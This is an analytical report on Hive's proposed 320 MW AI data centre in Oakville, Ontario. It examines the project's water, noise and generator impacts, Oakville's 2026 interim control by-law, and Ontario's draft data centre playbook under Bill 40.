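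Water use is probably the easiest concern to settle, because it depends almost entirely on the design. Hive promises "closed-loop cooling systems with no-water use".

If Hive's facility ran at 320 MW all year and got rid of all its heat through evaporative cooling, it would evaporate about 4.2 billion litres of water. Evaporating a litre absorbs about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing 1 MWh takes about 1,500 litres. Real systems need more, because operators must regularly drain some water to the sewer to stop minerals building up. At The Narwhal's upper estimate of 25.5 million litres a year for each megawatt, the facility would need about 8.2 billion litres a year, or 22 million litres a day.

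A closed loop avoids nearly all of this and produces little wastewater beyond what the staff generate. It still needs to be filled once and topped up after leaks or maintenance. If Halton strictly applied the ban on municipal cooling water that Marianne Meed Ward describes, Hive might need to explain where even the first fill would come from.

Dry cooling uses more electricity, particularly on hot afternoons, when the outdoor air carries away less heat. Ontario's electricity demand is also high then. The fans also have to move more air, so a design that solves the water problem can make noise harder to control.

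### Noise and backup generators

Hive's May announcement contains no information on noise or backup generators. A facility of this size would have many large fans. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, two identical fans are 3 decibels louder than one, and ten are 10 decibels louder than one. In open air, sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles.

If a bank of fans produced 65 decibels at 50 metres, the level would be about 59 decibels at 100 metres, 53 at 200 metres and 47 at 400 metres. Ontario's limits for fixed industrial and commercial sources start at 40 decibels, so meeting them in the quietest surroundings could require a greater distance, quieter fans or a barrier. The site has the area of a square about 320 metres on each side, which leaves little room to solve the problem with distance alone.

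Residents near a data centre in Dowagiac, a small city in Michigan, have complained about this kind of noise. About 300 people attended a council meeting on the facility in July 2026, and nearly 20 of them spoke, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale CEO breaks silence at contentious Dowagiac City Council meeting* (2026). Several lived on the street behind the building, whose open wall lets out much of the noise. Horne, the head of the company, replied that an interstate highway near his home was louder. He also offered to buy unhappy residents' homes at fair market value and pay their moving costs.

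The Dowagiac case shows how few options a company has once a noisy building is running. Oakville could ask for a noise study before construction and make the developer enclose the equipment or move it away from homes. The comparison with a highway does not establish how loud the Dowagiac facility is, and Hive need not copy its open-wall design.

Backup generators run far less often than fans, but covering 260 MW with 3 MW diesel units would take 87 of them, not counting spares. If the operator tested each one separately for an hour a month, a generator would be running for about four hours every working day. Testing several together would reduce the hours of noise but produce more noise and exhaust at once.

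The exhaust could also bring the site under Oakville's 2010 air quality by-law, which applies above 300 kilograms of fine particles a year. In the example above, a year of tests at full power would generate about 3,100 MWh, so the site would exceed that threshold if its engines emitted more than about 0.1 grams of particles per kilowatt-hour. Modern diesel engines with particle filters can stay below that level, but many older ones cannot. Running the engines during a long blackout would add to the year's emissions.

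Hive calls its electricity clean because most of Ontario's power comes from nuclear and hydroelectric plants. The province also burns natural gas, mostly when demand is high. A data centre running day and night would require burning some extra gas in those hours unless Ontario added enough clean supply to match its demand. The resulting emissions would come from power plants elsewhere, so a review limited to the Oakville site would miss them.

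### Jobs and tax revenue

Hive promises more than 800 construction jobs and "hundreds" of permanent skilled ones. The construction figure is plausible for a C$3.5 billion project, but those jobs end when the building is complete. The permanent figure is too vague for the town to compare with other uses of the land, because 200 jobs would be 8 per acre on the 25-acre site and 500 would be 20. Hive has not said how many of the permanent jobs would be on the site, or whether the total includes contractors.

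The York University report finds that data centres create "relatively few long‑term jobs compared with the scale of public infrastructure they require". It also identifies a "gap in publicly available information about these facilities", which makes it hard to check any developer's job promise against existing sites.

MaRS Discovery District and Mantle Climate give more weight to jobs outside the data centre. They argue that manufacturers, hospitals and researchers need secure computing nearby, and that places without it risk losing talent and investment. Hive makes a similar case for "sovereign" AI, by which it means computing that Canadians control. These benefits may be real, but a company in Waterloo could use the facility just as well as one down the street. The benefits would therefore be spread across Ontario or Canada, while the noise and the loss of employment land would be in Oakville.

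Property tax is the most direct benefit for the town, but the C$3.5 billion budget is a poor guide to the amount. The tax is based on the assessed value of land and buildings, and much of the cost of an AI data centre is chips and other computing equipment. The town would also share the revenue with Halton Region and the education system. Hive's announcement contains no tax estimate. To judge the benefit, Oakville would need to compare the likely assessment with that of a factory or office complex on the same 25 acres.

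### Local concerns and Hive's reply

Tom Adams, the councillor for the area that includes Hive's property, represents Ward 6, according to Now Toronto's *Oakville pauses data centre AI development*. He told council that Oakville needed evidence on how data centres affect electricity, water, wastewater and telecommunications, as well as employment lands and the character of the neighbourhood. CP24 reported that he called residents' health the most important concern.

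Hive had already answered the concern about water with its closed-loop design, but its public response to the other concerns was more general. After the August vote, spokesperson Nathan Fast said the company respected Oakville's right to develop planning rules for data centres, was still committed to the town and wanted to earn its trust "through openness and transparency". Hive could start by publishing a site plan, a noise study, the number of generators and the status of its grid connection.

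## The by-law of 11 August 2026: what it restricts and why council passed it

Oakville's council received the staff memo on data centres on 10 August and voted unanimously for By-law 2026-129 at a special meeting the next day. The moratorium's sponsor, Tom Adams, is the councillor for the area where Hive's subsidiary had bought land, The Canadian Press reported on 12 August. Before the vote, Mayor Rob Burton said council was acting "not out of fear, and not in reaction to any one application".

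The town explained the by-law in a news release on 11 August 2026 and in a formal notice ten days later. The release describes a one-year restriction on new development. The notice describes the by-law's purpose as ordering a study and contains most of the detail about which land the by-law covers.

### The facilities it restricts

The by-law applies to data centres, "enterprise computing facilities" and "similar high-intensity digital processing facilities". In the industry, an enterprise facility usually means one that a single organisation runs for its own computing, as a bank might. Naming it separately stops a company from arguing that the by-law covers only businesses that sell computing to others. The last phrase is a catch-all that would probably cover a bitcoin mine, which is also a building full of computers, though its owner might say it is not a data centre.

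The Town of Oakville's notice does not define these terms, set a minimum size or list any exemptions. On that wording, the moratorium applies to a 2 MW data centre as well as a 320 MW one. The notice is only a summary, though, so the by-law's own clauses would settle any dispute.

Other councils considered pausing only larger data centres. Mississauga's proposed pause applied only to those above 10 MW, as The Canadian Press reported in *Mississauga, Ont., council set to vote on temporary data centre moratorium* (2026). Sault Ste. Marie, in northern Ontario, asked its staff to draft a pause for those above 50 MW. A size cut-off spares small projects, but it also encourages developers to propose a facility just below the limit or to build in stages. Power capacity is also a poor measure of noise, because a small data centre with loud fans near homes can disturb more people than a large one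 far away.

Server rooms are the hardest case. Most large offices, hospitals and factories have one, and Ontario zoning by-laws usually treat it as accessory, meaning that it serves and is subordinate to the building's main use. Under that approach, an insurance company could still build an office with a server room on Oakville's employment land, but not a separate building for its servers. The words "high-intensity" support the same reading. A factory that wanted to add several megawatts of AI computing would be harder to classify, and the notice offers little guidance on such a case.

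Expansions raise a similar problem. In July, Mississauga's staff warned that a city-wide freeze could affect businesses already running or expanding data centres there, according to The Pointer's *Mississauga becomes first Ontario city to pause new AI data centres* (2026). This is less of a concern in Oakville, which has no large data centres, according to Now Toronto's *‘It’s responsible’ Why Oakville is hitting pause on new data centres*. A small one operating lawfully on 11 August can continue, but its owner would probably have to wait to expand it, since the town says the by-law restricts "new development".

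### The land it covers

The by-law applies to land with certain designations, which are the land categories in an official plan. It covers the Business Employment, Industrial and Business Commercial designations in the Livable Oakville Plan, which applies to most of the town. It also covers the Employment District designation in the North Oakville East Secondary Plan, which applies to a newer growth area north of Dundas Street. The notice also includes land designated Parkway Belt West.

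The town does not explain in the notice why it chose these designations, but the zoning suggests a reason. Employment land might already be zoned to permit a data centre, whereas a developer who wanted to build one on a residential street would need a rezoning, which council could refuse.

Two of Oakville's neighbours fit data centres into existing zoning categories. Burlington's zoning by-law treats a data centre as an "information and data processing" use or an "office" use, according to the City of Burlington's *Data Centres*. Mississauga's rules do not define data centres, so the city classes them under warehousing or under science and technology facilities. Neither Oakville's notice nor its news release identifies the category that would apply in Oakville. If town officials also classed data centres under an existing use, a developer could already have the right to build one on many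 sites.

Each employment zone matches the official plan designation of the same name, according to the Town of Oakville's *Zoning By-law 2014-014* (2014). So an owner can usually tell from a property's zone whether the freeze applies.

In the news release, Burton said that "a data centre could happen anywhere in Town". This is an overstatement if he meant any parcel of land, because a house lot would need rezoning first. It is more accurate if he meant any ward, since all seven contain land that the by-law covers.

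The list of designations may leave gaps. Burlington allows data centres in its larger commercial areas as well as its employment areas. Oakville's 2014 zoning by-law created an Office Employment zone, but the notice lists no office designation. If a data centre can count as an office in Oakville, as it can in Burlington, a developer could look for an office or commercial site outside the freeze. A 320 MW campus would be very unlikely to fit on such a site, but a converted office building might hold a few megawatts of servers.

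In the 1970s the province reserved the Parkway Belt West, a belt of land west and north of Toronto, for highways, power lines and open space. It now plans to revoke the Parkway Belt West Plan. *Oakville adopts Official Plan amendment affecting Parkway Belt West lands*, in Ontario Construction News, reports that Oakville's council adopted new policies and maps for the affected land in January 2026. Leaving this land out of the freeze could have created a gap in it just as the land's rules were changing. Sites beside a power corridor may also appeal to developers who need a large grid connection.

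It is unclear from the notice how much of the Parkway Belt land the by-law covers. In one sentence, the town mentions this land as part of the Employment District designation, which suggests that the by-law covers only the part within that district. The town's description of the site refers to "employment land uses or Parkway Belt West", which suggests that it covers more. An owner in the belt would need to check the by-law itself.

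### The study it orders

The notice describes a planning review of noise, vibration, emissions and compatibility with nearby land, and directs staff to analyse rules that could reduce the harm. The news release also lists environmental sustainability, "energy supply and affordability", water supply and other utilities, to the extent that the town is responsible for them.

The shorter list better fits section 38, which is limited to land use policy, while the longer one is closer to what residents and councillors were asking about. Staff can look into both, as long as the planning study is thorough enough to justify the freeze on its own.

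The release contains no budget or completion date for the study. The town promised details on timing "as the work progresses".

### The appeal period

The by-law took effect on 11 August 2026 and lasts until 11 August 2027. The town gave 1 October as the last day to appeal. Fifty days from the vote is 30 September, the National Day for Truth and Reconciliation, and the town may have allowed one more day because of the holiday.

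Nobody appealed the by-law, according to a 16 October update on the Town of Oakville's *Data centres* (2026) page. Neighbouring Burlington could also have appealed, as Hive could, because the town had notified it too. Burlington's councillors received a copy of the notice on 28 August in the city's *Council Information Package* (2026).

Landowners may have had reasons other than agreement with the freeze for not appealing. An appeal costs money and might have ended the freeze only a few weeks early, and an owner with no plans for a data centre had little reason to object. Because no one appealed, the town does not have to defend the first year at the Ontario Land Tribunal while its staff do the study.

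### Burton's and Adams's reasons

Burton based his case on the precautionary principle, the idea that a government may act against a serious possible harm before it has full proof. He said it "means acting now and not waiting". The Supreme Court of Canada referred to the principle in 2001 when it upheld a pesticide by-law passed by the town of Hudson, Quebec.

Adams argued for getting the evidence first. He called further study "not only appropriate" but responsible. In the news release, where the town published his statement alongside Burton's, he said Oakville needed "the right safeguards in place before any proposals come forward". His reasons for supporting the by-law differed somewhat from Burton's, because his argument justifies a freeze only while staff are collecting evidence the town can use, whereas Burton's could justify one even if the study took years.

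Precaution is a better argument for a short pause than for a ban, because a pause does less harm if the feared problems turn out to be small, and council can end it early. But almost any new building could cause some harm, so precaution alone gives council no way to decide which buildings to stop. The town needs the kind of evidence Adams asked for to make that decision.

Some of that evidence already existed for electricity. The motion that Burton seconded at Ontario's Big City Mayors on 16 August cites the IESO's regional plan for Halton, which found that growing demand "could require major investments in large-scale transmission infrastructure". The motion attributes this growth mainly to urban growth, economic development, and the switch to electric heating and vehicles. The IESO's draft forecast also accounts for data centres, although the motion does not identify any particular project.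 Halton's grid may therefore need expensive work even without Hive.

This supports Adams's concern about electricity, but it is a weaker argument for a municipal freeze. The IESO and the utilities plan the grid, and they would have had to study Hive's connection anyway. Oakville has a better case for studying noise, generator exhaust and the loss of employment land, because its own planning rules can address at least part of each.

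The federal government did not object to the by-law. The office of Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, told Now Toronto that data centres were "essential to Canada's digital sovereignty" and that municipal planning, provincial review and the utilities' own processes should address local concerns. It supported Oakville's responsibility to study them. A week before the vote, the Council of Canadians, an advocacy group, had called for moratoria across the country.

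### Whether the town could have waited

Oakville had no data centre application in August, so the need for a freeze is open to question. It depends partly on what the town could have done under the ordinary process.

If Hive had needed a rezoning, town staff would have reviewed traffic, noise from cooling and backup equipment, electricity and water demand, and the effects on the environment and nearby land. The town would have held a formal public meeting, and council would have made the decision. With that much control, the town would have gained little from a freeze except time to write better rules.

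If the zoning already allowed the project, the town would have had much less control. Hive would probably have needed only site plan approval, which covers matters such as a building's layout, access and outside appearance. Since 2022, Ontario law has required councils to leave site plan decisions to staff, so councillors would not have voted on the project. Staff could have asked for design changes but could not have refused the project because they disliked the use.

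Even then, council could have waited for Hive to apply, because only a building permit protects an unbuilt project from an interim control by-law. A permit for a facility of Hive's size would take months of review, so council would have had plenty of time to call a special meeting.

Ottawa chose something close to this approach. In August its council ordered a study and told staff to report any large data centre proposal so that it could consider a separate moratorium for each, according to The Canadian Press' *Here's how some Ontario municipalities are grappling with new AI data centres* (2026). This avoids stopping projects that nobody objects to. It also saves the limited time that section 38 allows until there is a proposal, whereas Oakville's one-year term began before anyone had applied.

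But a freeze passed in response to one application seems more like it targets one company. Prologis, an American property firm that wanted to build a 40 MW data centre in Mississauga, made this kind of complaint in July. Alireza Harandi, a Prologis executive, objected to a prohibition that would apply to "an application already deemed complete and undergoing detailed technical review". He called an interim control by-law "a blunt instrument" and said the company would appeal. Hive could not make the same argument in Oakville because it had not applied.

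Acting early also carries a legal risk. Graham Walsh, Mississauga's city solicitor, told his council that an interim control by-law was an important tool but not one to use lightly. Staff there usually prefer to do the analysis before a freeze, because the city would need evidence and a clear rationale to defend it at the Tribunal. Oakville's council had a staff memo but received it only the day before the vote. A few more weeks of work would have put the town in a stronger position, although nobody appealed, so the Tribunal never examined its case for the by-law.

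On balance, the freeze was not strictly necessary on 11 August. Council could have ordered the study, told staff to watch for applications and kept the by-law ready. By acting early, it gained a general rule that applied before any company had spent money on an application. That seems a reasonable choice, provided the town finishes the study within the year. If the study runs late, Oakville will have used up months of protection when it had no application to stop.

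A freeze also cannot stop the province from allowing a data centre. Walsh warned that a minister's zoning order, which lets the province set a site's zoning itself, can "override everything" in a municipality's planning rules, including an interim control by-law. He added that the current government was issuing more of these orders than earlier governments had. If Hive sought such an order, it would need the province's support but not council's.

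### Hive's response and what the delay costs it

After the vote, Hive issued a conciliatory statement that, as CP24 noted, did not address the moratorium itself. The company did not appeal the by-law before the deadline.

A developer has practical reasons to respond this way. Hive will still need the town's cooperation after August 2027, and a long dispute could make that harder to get. The freeze may also delay the project by less than a year, because Hive could use the time to complete any remaining grid connection studies.

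Hive's subsidiary paid C$58 million for the two parcels, so holding the land for a year would cost about C$4 million at an assumed financing rate of 7%. That is a small amount for a C$3.5 billion project. Losing a tenant who needed the computing capacity in 2027 could cost Hive far more, but the company had not named one.

### Which municipality was first

Hamilton, Mississauga and Oakville all have some claim to have been first. Hamilton's council was the first in Canada to vote on a one-year data centre freeze, according to The Canadian Press, but it defeated the proposal 10 to 6 on 15 July.

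The confusion is mostly about Mississauga. The Pointer reported that the city's council directed staff on 29 July to prepare an interim control by-law and would vote on it on 16 September. *Mississauga moves to pause data centre development* (City of Mississauga, 2026) describes the July decision in the same way. But The Pointer's article also said that the July vote had made Mississauga the only municipality in Ontario to pause new data centres.

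Oakville became the first municipality in Ontario to have a data centre moratorium in force when its council passed the by-law on 11 August. Mississauga approved its pause 36 days later, as announced in City of Mississauga's *Mississauga approves temporary pause for large-scale data centre development* (2026). Under section 38, the restriction begins only when council passes the by-law, not when it instructs staff, so a developer in Mississauga could still have received a permit in August.

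## The province's draft playbook of 13 August 2026 and the 2025 law behind it

Until December 2025, an Ontario utility had little ground for refusing a data centre that was ready to pay for its connection. One purpose of Ontario's *Electricity Act, 1998* is to give consumers "non-discriminatory access" to power lines, so a utility had to treat a data centre's request much as it would a factory's. Bill 40, which became law that month, made an exception to that rule. The draft playbook of August 2026 was the province's first detailed proposal for using the exception.

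### Section 28.1 of the Electricity Act

The exception is in section 28.1, which Bill 40 added to the Electricity Act. It bars a transmission company or local distributor from connecting a "specified load facility" until the company is satisfied that the facility meets requirements set by regulation, according to the Government of Ontario's *Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025* (2025). Cabinet makes regulations without a vote in the legislature.

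A specified load facility can be a data centre that meets cabinet's criteria, such as size or location, or any other facility whose demand exceeds an amount that cabinet chooses. The province could therefore later extend the rule to steel mills or hydrogen plants.

Cabinet can require an approval, attach conditions to it and decide who gives it. The criteria may cover economic development, job creation and anything else cabinet considers "necessary or advisable". Because these criteria are so broad, a developer that was refused approval would have little in the Act to support a challenge.

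The province's control can continue after a data centre opens. If the facility breaks a condition, its utility must follow a process set out in the regulation, which can include a warning, a chance to fix the problem and finally disconnection. Section 28.1 also overrides the Ontario Energy Board's codes and licences. It exempts any facility whose connection request reached a utility before 3 June 2025, the day the government introduced the bill. Hive has not said when it asked for power, but its subsidiary's first reported land purchase in Oakville was in January 2026, so the exemption seems unlikely to apply.

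The Act lets cabinet write a regulation that would give the energy minister the final decision on connections. The government often describes the Act itself as giving the minister that decision, as in the August news release reprinted in Motion and Mechatronics' *Ontario Launches Data Centre Playbook* (2026). The Act does not define a data centre, set a size threshold or name who approves connections.

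The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines started consulting on the regulation in September 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. It proposed that the minister approve connections and gave "greater than 50 megawatts" as an example of a threshold. It asked ten questions, including how long decisions should take, how to balance data centres against mining and manufacturing, and how to attract projects to northern Ontario.

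The government had not released a draft regulation when the law firm Torys reviewed the Act in December 2025, in *The Protect Ontario By Securing Affordable Energy For Generations Act, 2025* (2025). On 24 August 2026, the law firm Wildeboer Dellelce (2026) described the regulation as the "key outstanding piece". Section 28.1 did not yet apply to any data centre, more than eight months after Bill 40 became law.

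Torys also found that the government had not included cryptocurrency mining among its priorities in its statements in the legislature. Hive still earns most of its revenue from mining, so it may have to convince the province that the computers at its AI facility will not mine bitcoin.

### The connection queue

The province wanted this control because developers were requesting so much electricity. The Canadian Press' *New data centres will pay all energy costs* (2026) reports that the IESO had counted connection requests from data centre projects totalling about 7,000 MW, double the March figure. An earlier version of the story by Omstead (2026) dates the count to July. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines estimated in its consultation notice of 13 August that proposals from data centres that had applied for connections "could total more than 10,000 MW cumulatively".

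Growth alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the IESO's count rose by only about 1,000 MW between May and July. The ministry gave no breakdown, but the two figures probably measure different things. The ministry's wording is broad enough to include requests to local distributors and later phases of projects that would expand over several years, while the IESO may have counted only firm requests to connect to the grid it runs. The IESO's figure is the better measure of the queue's size in July, and the ministry's is best read as a rough estimate of how large the proposals could become.

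At 7,000 MW, the requests equal 28% of Ontario's recent peak demand, or about 22 projects of Hive's size. At 10,000 MW, they equal 40%, or about 31 such projects.

The count also changes quickly. The IESO reported about 6,000 MW in May, up 70% in two months, according to The Canadian Press' *Data centres top Ottawa's big power requests, placing pressure on local utility*. That implies about 3,500 MW in March. Two other figures are undated. Toronto Region Board of Trade's *Ontario's Next Power Play* quotes IESO executive Chuck Farmer, who put the queue at 8,400 MW. A government release, reposted as Michael Parsa MPP's *Ontario’s Energy Plan Unlocking Opportunities in the Digital Economy*, gives more than 6,500 MW. The release probably dates from 2025, because it describes the approval rule as a plan. If so, either the queue shrank by almost half before March 2026 or the government and the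 IESO counted it differently.

None of these numbers is a forecast, since most of the projects are at an early stage and developers can pause or withdraw them. The IESO's *2026 Annual Planning Outlook Demand Forecast Module* (2026) forecasts much lower demand. In its most likely scenario, data centres use 4.5 million MWh in 2027 and 22.6 million MWh in 2050. The 2050 figure averages about 2,600 MW over the year, well under half of what developers had requested by July. The IESO had finished this forecast by September 2025, before the queue doubled, so its next one may be higher.

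In an earlier outlook, the IESO expected 16 more data centres to connect within ten years. They would account for 13% of new electricity demand but only 4% of total demand, according to *Connecting Data Centres in Ontario*, an article in the journal Energy Regulation Quarterly. Planners were therefore already assuming that many of the data centres requesting connections would never be built. The playbook would let the province choose which ones get built. Harricks and Shyaka, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describe this as the end of the "first-come, first-served" model for connections.

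### What the draft proposed

Premier Doug Ford released the draft on 13 August at a provincial government data centre in Guelph, a city west of Toronto. It was a short slide presentation with no legal force, so a developer who requested a connection that month did not have to meet any of its criteria. The ministry took comments for 30 days, half the time it had allowed in 2025, and wrote that it was "considering drafting a proposed regulation".

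The Government of Ontario based the draft on three principles. The first is that data centres must invest substantially in Ontario and in the communities around them. The province gave examples, including community centres, parks, roads, broadband and apprenticeships for workers changing careers, but did not set a minimum amount.

The second principle was that data centres should pay the full cost of their electricity, including any new power plants and transmission lines they need. The province also proposed a separate electricity rate for data centres above 1 MW, as a companion measure outside the playbook. Energy minister Stephen Lecce promised that data centres would pay "every single cent".

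That promise was clearer for electricity customers than for taxpayers. Bill 40 also lets the minister pay transmission companies from public funds, and the Ontario Energy Board must then lower their rates to match. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains in *Bill 40* (2025) that this allows the province to move some transmission costs from electricity customers to taxpayers. Taxpayers could therefore help pay for a new line for data centres even if household bills stayed the same.

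Under the third principle, the province would offer developers only non-financial help, consisting of assistance with permits and "white glove service", in which officials guide a project through the government's processes. Ford said no data centre would get a "freebie" and "we're only going to pick a few of you". Reevely (2026), in *Ontario to charge new data centres more for power*, contrasted this with Alberta, whose premier wants her province to be the most attractive place in North America to build a data centre.

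The province proposed to judge projects through two assessments. One, the system impact assessment, would consider whether a grid connection was feasible, what upgrades it required, whether the developer had committed to paying for them, and any plan to generate power on the site. The IESO's existing study of the same name covers reliability and engineering, while the playbook's version would also cover who pays. The province did not explain whether it would expand that study or add another, which could lengthen an already slow process for developers.

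The strategic priority assessment would determine how much Ontario wanted the project. It had three pillars.

| Pillar | What a data centre should do |
|---|---|
| Economic development | Create high-quality jobs; bring in investment and tax revenue; use Ontario and Canadian suppliers where feasible; help Ontario businesses become more productive, partly by giving smaller firms access to computing power |
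| Data security and digital sovereignty | Strengthen Ontario's or Canada's control over sensitive data and critical systems; meet cybersecurity goals; preferably have Canadian owners and operators; fit federal plans on where data is stored |
| Communities and public confidence | Benefit the host community; train and hire local workers; seek local support; avoid straining the municipality and its utilities; limit water use, noise, emissions and electronic waste |

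The draft left unclear whether a project had to satisfy all three pillars. McCarthy Tétrault told clients in *Ontario Launches Data Centre Playbook* (2026) that the province would approve only proposals that met them. But the draft described an assessment of "how well" a project supported the pillars, "particularly where projects compete for scarce electricity capacity". This wording makes the pillars look more like a way to rank competing projects, and a project that supports them only moderately well might still connect where there is spare power.

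The draft also did not assign weights to the pillars. Shion Guha, a University of Toronto professor who studies AI governance, asked whether a strong economic case could outweigh weak data security or community investment, according to The Pointer's *‘Huge gaps’ in Doug Ford’s data centre plan, advocates say*. He was also surprised that the draft did not distinguish small data centres from hyperscale ones. The province had left the size threshold to the future regulation.

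The weight given to each criterion could decide the result for a project like Hive's. Its closed-loop cooling and case for "sovereign" AI fit the criteria well, but its vague promise of jobs and Oakville's freeze, passed two days earlier, could count against it.

### What municipalities would get

Under the draft, developers would have to "seek local support" through engagement. A council's opposition could count against a project, but the council could not veto its power connection. *Ontario's Data Centre Playbook* (2026), by AMCTO, the association of Ontario's municipal managers, clerks and treasurers, points out that municipalities would keep control of land use. Oakville's moratorium would therefore remain in force whatever the province decided about Hive's power.

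The criterion on municipal capacity may be more useful to a town than the one on local support. In a footnote, the province explained that capacity includes the staff time needed to check a proposal against zoning and building standards, and the money for roads, water and sewers. A town can estimate the cost of a new sewer, but it would have more trouble proving that a developer's benefits are not "significant and meaningful" because, as AMCTO noted, the province had not settled how to define, negotiate or enforce such benefits.

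Local support could also be hard to measure. Katie Steinfeld, who created a public tracker of Ontario data centres, told The Pointer that local approval often requires "no public meeting and no council vote". In those cases, the province would have no formal local decision to consult, and a developer could cite an information session as proof of engagement.

The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive research institute, argued that communities need the power to refuse a data centre, not just the chance to bargain over one the province already favours. Keith Brooks of the advocacy group Environmental Defence also wanted municipalities to have a yes-or-no decision. The draft added no such power, though it left councils' zoning powers in place. The objection matters most where zoning already permits data centres, because the province's assessment of local support might then be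 residents' best chance of stopping one.

Ford dismissed the local moratoriums as "NIMBYism" ("not in my back yard"). He called them hypocritical because residents, businesses and hospitals in those municipalities all use data centres. This is a reasonable argument for building data centres somewhere in Ontario, but it does not show that a particular site is suitable. Guha also criticised moratoriums, calling them a "knee-jerk reaction", but he blamed them on the lack of rules, which had led residents to protest.

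### Enforcement and disclosure

A developer could win approval by promising efficient cooling or local apprenticeships and then fail to deliver. Guha told The Pointer the province needed a way to penalize developers who did this. Ontario Green Party leader Mike Schreiner said almost none of the proposals had "enforceable components". The policy newsletter Orbit Policy raised the same problem in *A Quick Look at Ontario's Data Centre Playbook*, citing broken promises by data centre companies in Chile.

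The draft contained no penalties, but Bill 40 already provides for one. Cabinet can make a developer's promises conditions of approval, and a utility can disconnect a data centre that breaks them if the regulation allows it. That regulation was still missing. Disconnection is also too severe for most failures. If an owner had trained too few apprentices, for example, a minister would be reluctant to cut power to a building that stores hospital records. Fines or a forfeited deposit would be easier to use.

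The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wanted the public to learn, before approval, who owns a data centre, what it will do and how much electricity and water it will use. It also wanted records of meetings between developers and the government, and limits on non-disclosure agreements. At least five companies were lobbying the province in support of data centres, according to The Pointer. The province described its method as "transparent" but did not commit to publishing the assessments. Under Bill 40, a regulation could require written reasons for each decision, but the Act does not require the government to publish them.

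Ted Hsu, a Liberal member of the legislature, objected to the government's freedom to decide what counts as economic growth. He warned that the Ontario Energy Board could then put other goals ahead of consumers' interests. The wording of Bill 40 gives his concern some support. Under the bill, the IESO is to support growth "in a manner that protects the interests of consumers", but the board's new objective lacks that phrase. The board still has its older duty to protect consumers on price, so it would have to balance that duty against the new objective.

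### Gas, water and noise

The Pembina Institute, a clean energy think tank, was among the more favourable critics. Its first response was *Ontario’s new data centre playbook signals right priorities on future development* (2026). *Playing to win* (2026), a later submission, argued that developers' money could help pay for clean power, storage and grid equipment that Ontario needs anyway. The institute asked the province to favour data centres that bring new low-emission supply, and to let developers buy power directly from new renewable projects. It also wanted data centres to cut their demand when the grid is under strain.

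These recommendations address a gap in the draft, in which the province encouraged developers to generate their own electricity but did not restrict the fuel they could use. Brooks worried that this would become a "lifeline for gas plants". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wanted limits on gas and diesel, and pointed to Ireland, which now requires data centres to meet 80% of their annual demand from additional renewable sources.

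Lecce answered in terms of cost, saying the province would protect families' bills by giving priority to projects that generate their own power. A gas plant beside a data centre could protect bills and still raise Ontario's emissions. The draft listed emissions among the impacts to minimise, but it did not explain how the province would treat a project that did both.

Ford said that critics of data centres' water use were often misinformed because the centres do not have to use much. He is right that the technology can keep use low. The draft recommended closed-loop and waterless cooling, which it claimed could bring water use below that of a golf course. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives replied that recommending a technology does not limit how much water a facility uses. Closed loops can also contain glycol and anti-corrosion chemicals. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, wastewater from a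 closed-loop system at a Meta data centre entered the city's sewers, and the city tightened its disposal rules.

Brooks did not want data centres in areas short of water and gave Guelph, where Ford was speaking, as an example because it depends largely on groundwater. Orbit Policy noted that the province advertised its "ample land" without steering projects away from farms. Ontario has lost 2.8 million acres of farmland, or 18%, in 35 years. Guha said the draft did not mention consulting Indigenous peoples, although developers might propose sites near their territories.

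The government said it would advance only projects that met its "strict environmental standards around water consumption and noise", according to Motion and Mechatronics. The draft set no limits in litres or decibels, though Ontario's existing noise guidelines would still apply. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wanted a standard suited to equipment that runs day and night, and minimum distances from homes.

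### Digital sovereignty and jobs

Ford repeatedly presented data centres as protection against the United States. He said Ontario could build its own or "let President Trump run us over". But keeping data in Ontario does not guarantee Canadian control of it. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cited the CLOUD Act, an American law that can require companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they store abroad. Guha pointed out that a data centre in Canada may still depend on foreign chips, servers and AI models.

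The province recognised part of this problem. Its draft gave preference to Canadian owners and operators, and it had written to the federal AI minister asking for stronger privacy and sovereignty protections. But Canadian ownership was only a preference, and a Canadian owner could still rent its computers to an American company. Who runs the software and who can legally demand the data would be a better test than the building's location.

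The government said AI would add $122 billion to the economy by 2035 and create more than 17,000 jobs a year. Those figures are for AI adoption across Ontario, so they do not measure how many people data centres would employ. Orbit Policy cited research from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which found that data centres create jobs but fewer than their supporters claim. The research also found that local wages did not change, while home prices rose by 2% to 5%.

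The province said it would judge success partly by evidence of how many jobs a project creates and how much it invests. This evidence would help if developers had to report permanent jobs separately from construction jobs. The promise of computing power for smaller Ontario businesses was weaker, because the draft did not require data centres to reserve capacity for them or set a price.

### Developers and municipalities

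In advice to clients, the law firm McCarthy Tétrault expected most developers to welcome being encouraged to generate their own power, because they can often get electricity sooner that way than through the grid. It also noted that Ontario's proposed 1 MW threshold for the higher rate was low. Quebec's threshold is 5 MW.

Financing could be a bigger problem. The law firm Miller Thomson told lenders and investors to consider whether a project would remain "bankable" if its connection depended on provincial approval. Nobody could reliably predict how a minister would weigh jobs against data sovereignty, whereas an engineer can estimate whether the grid can carry a new load. Hive would have to finance its project under that uncertainty. Clear weights and deadlines would help developers like Hive as much as they would help their critics.

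Municipalities mostly accepted that the province should have a framework but disagreed about what it should contain. The City of Cambridge, west of Halton, wrote in September that it "strongly supports" a coordinated approach across Ontario. Its council had asked the province to finish the playbook faster, and Mayor Jan Liggett wanted new ways besides development charges to collect money from data centres, according to CTV News' *Cambridge urges province to speed up data centre framework*.

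The council of Kincardine, the Lake Huron municipality that is home to the Bruce nuclear station, discussed the draft on 26 August, and the Municipality of Kincardine (2026) published recommendations the next day. It asked the province to give municipalities a mandatory role in approvals and to consider permanent jobs and training, as well as construction jobs, when judging economic benefits, according to Sarnia News Today's *Kincardine seeks mandatory municipal role in data centre approvals* (2026). It also wanted developers to plan for emergencies, electronic waste and the eventual closure of their buildings. The costs of these could fall on a municipality long after it had spent a developer's initial contribution.

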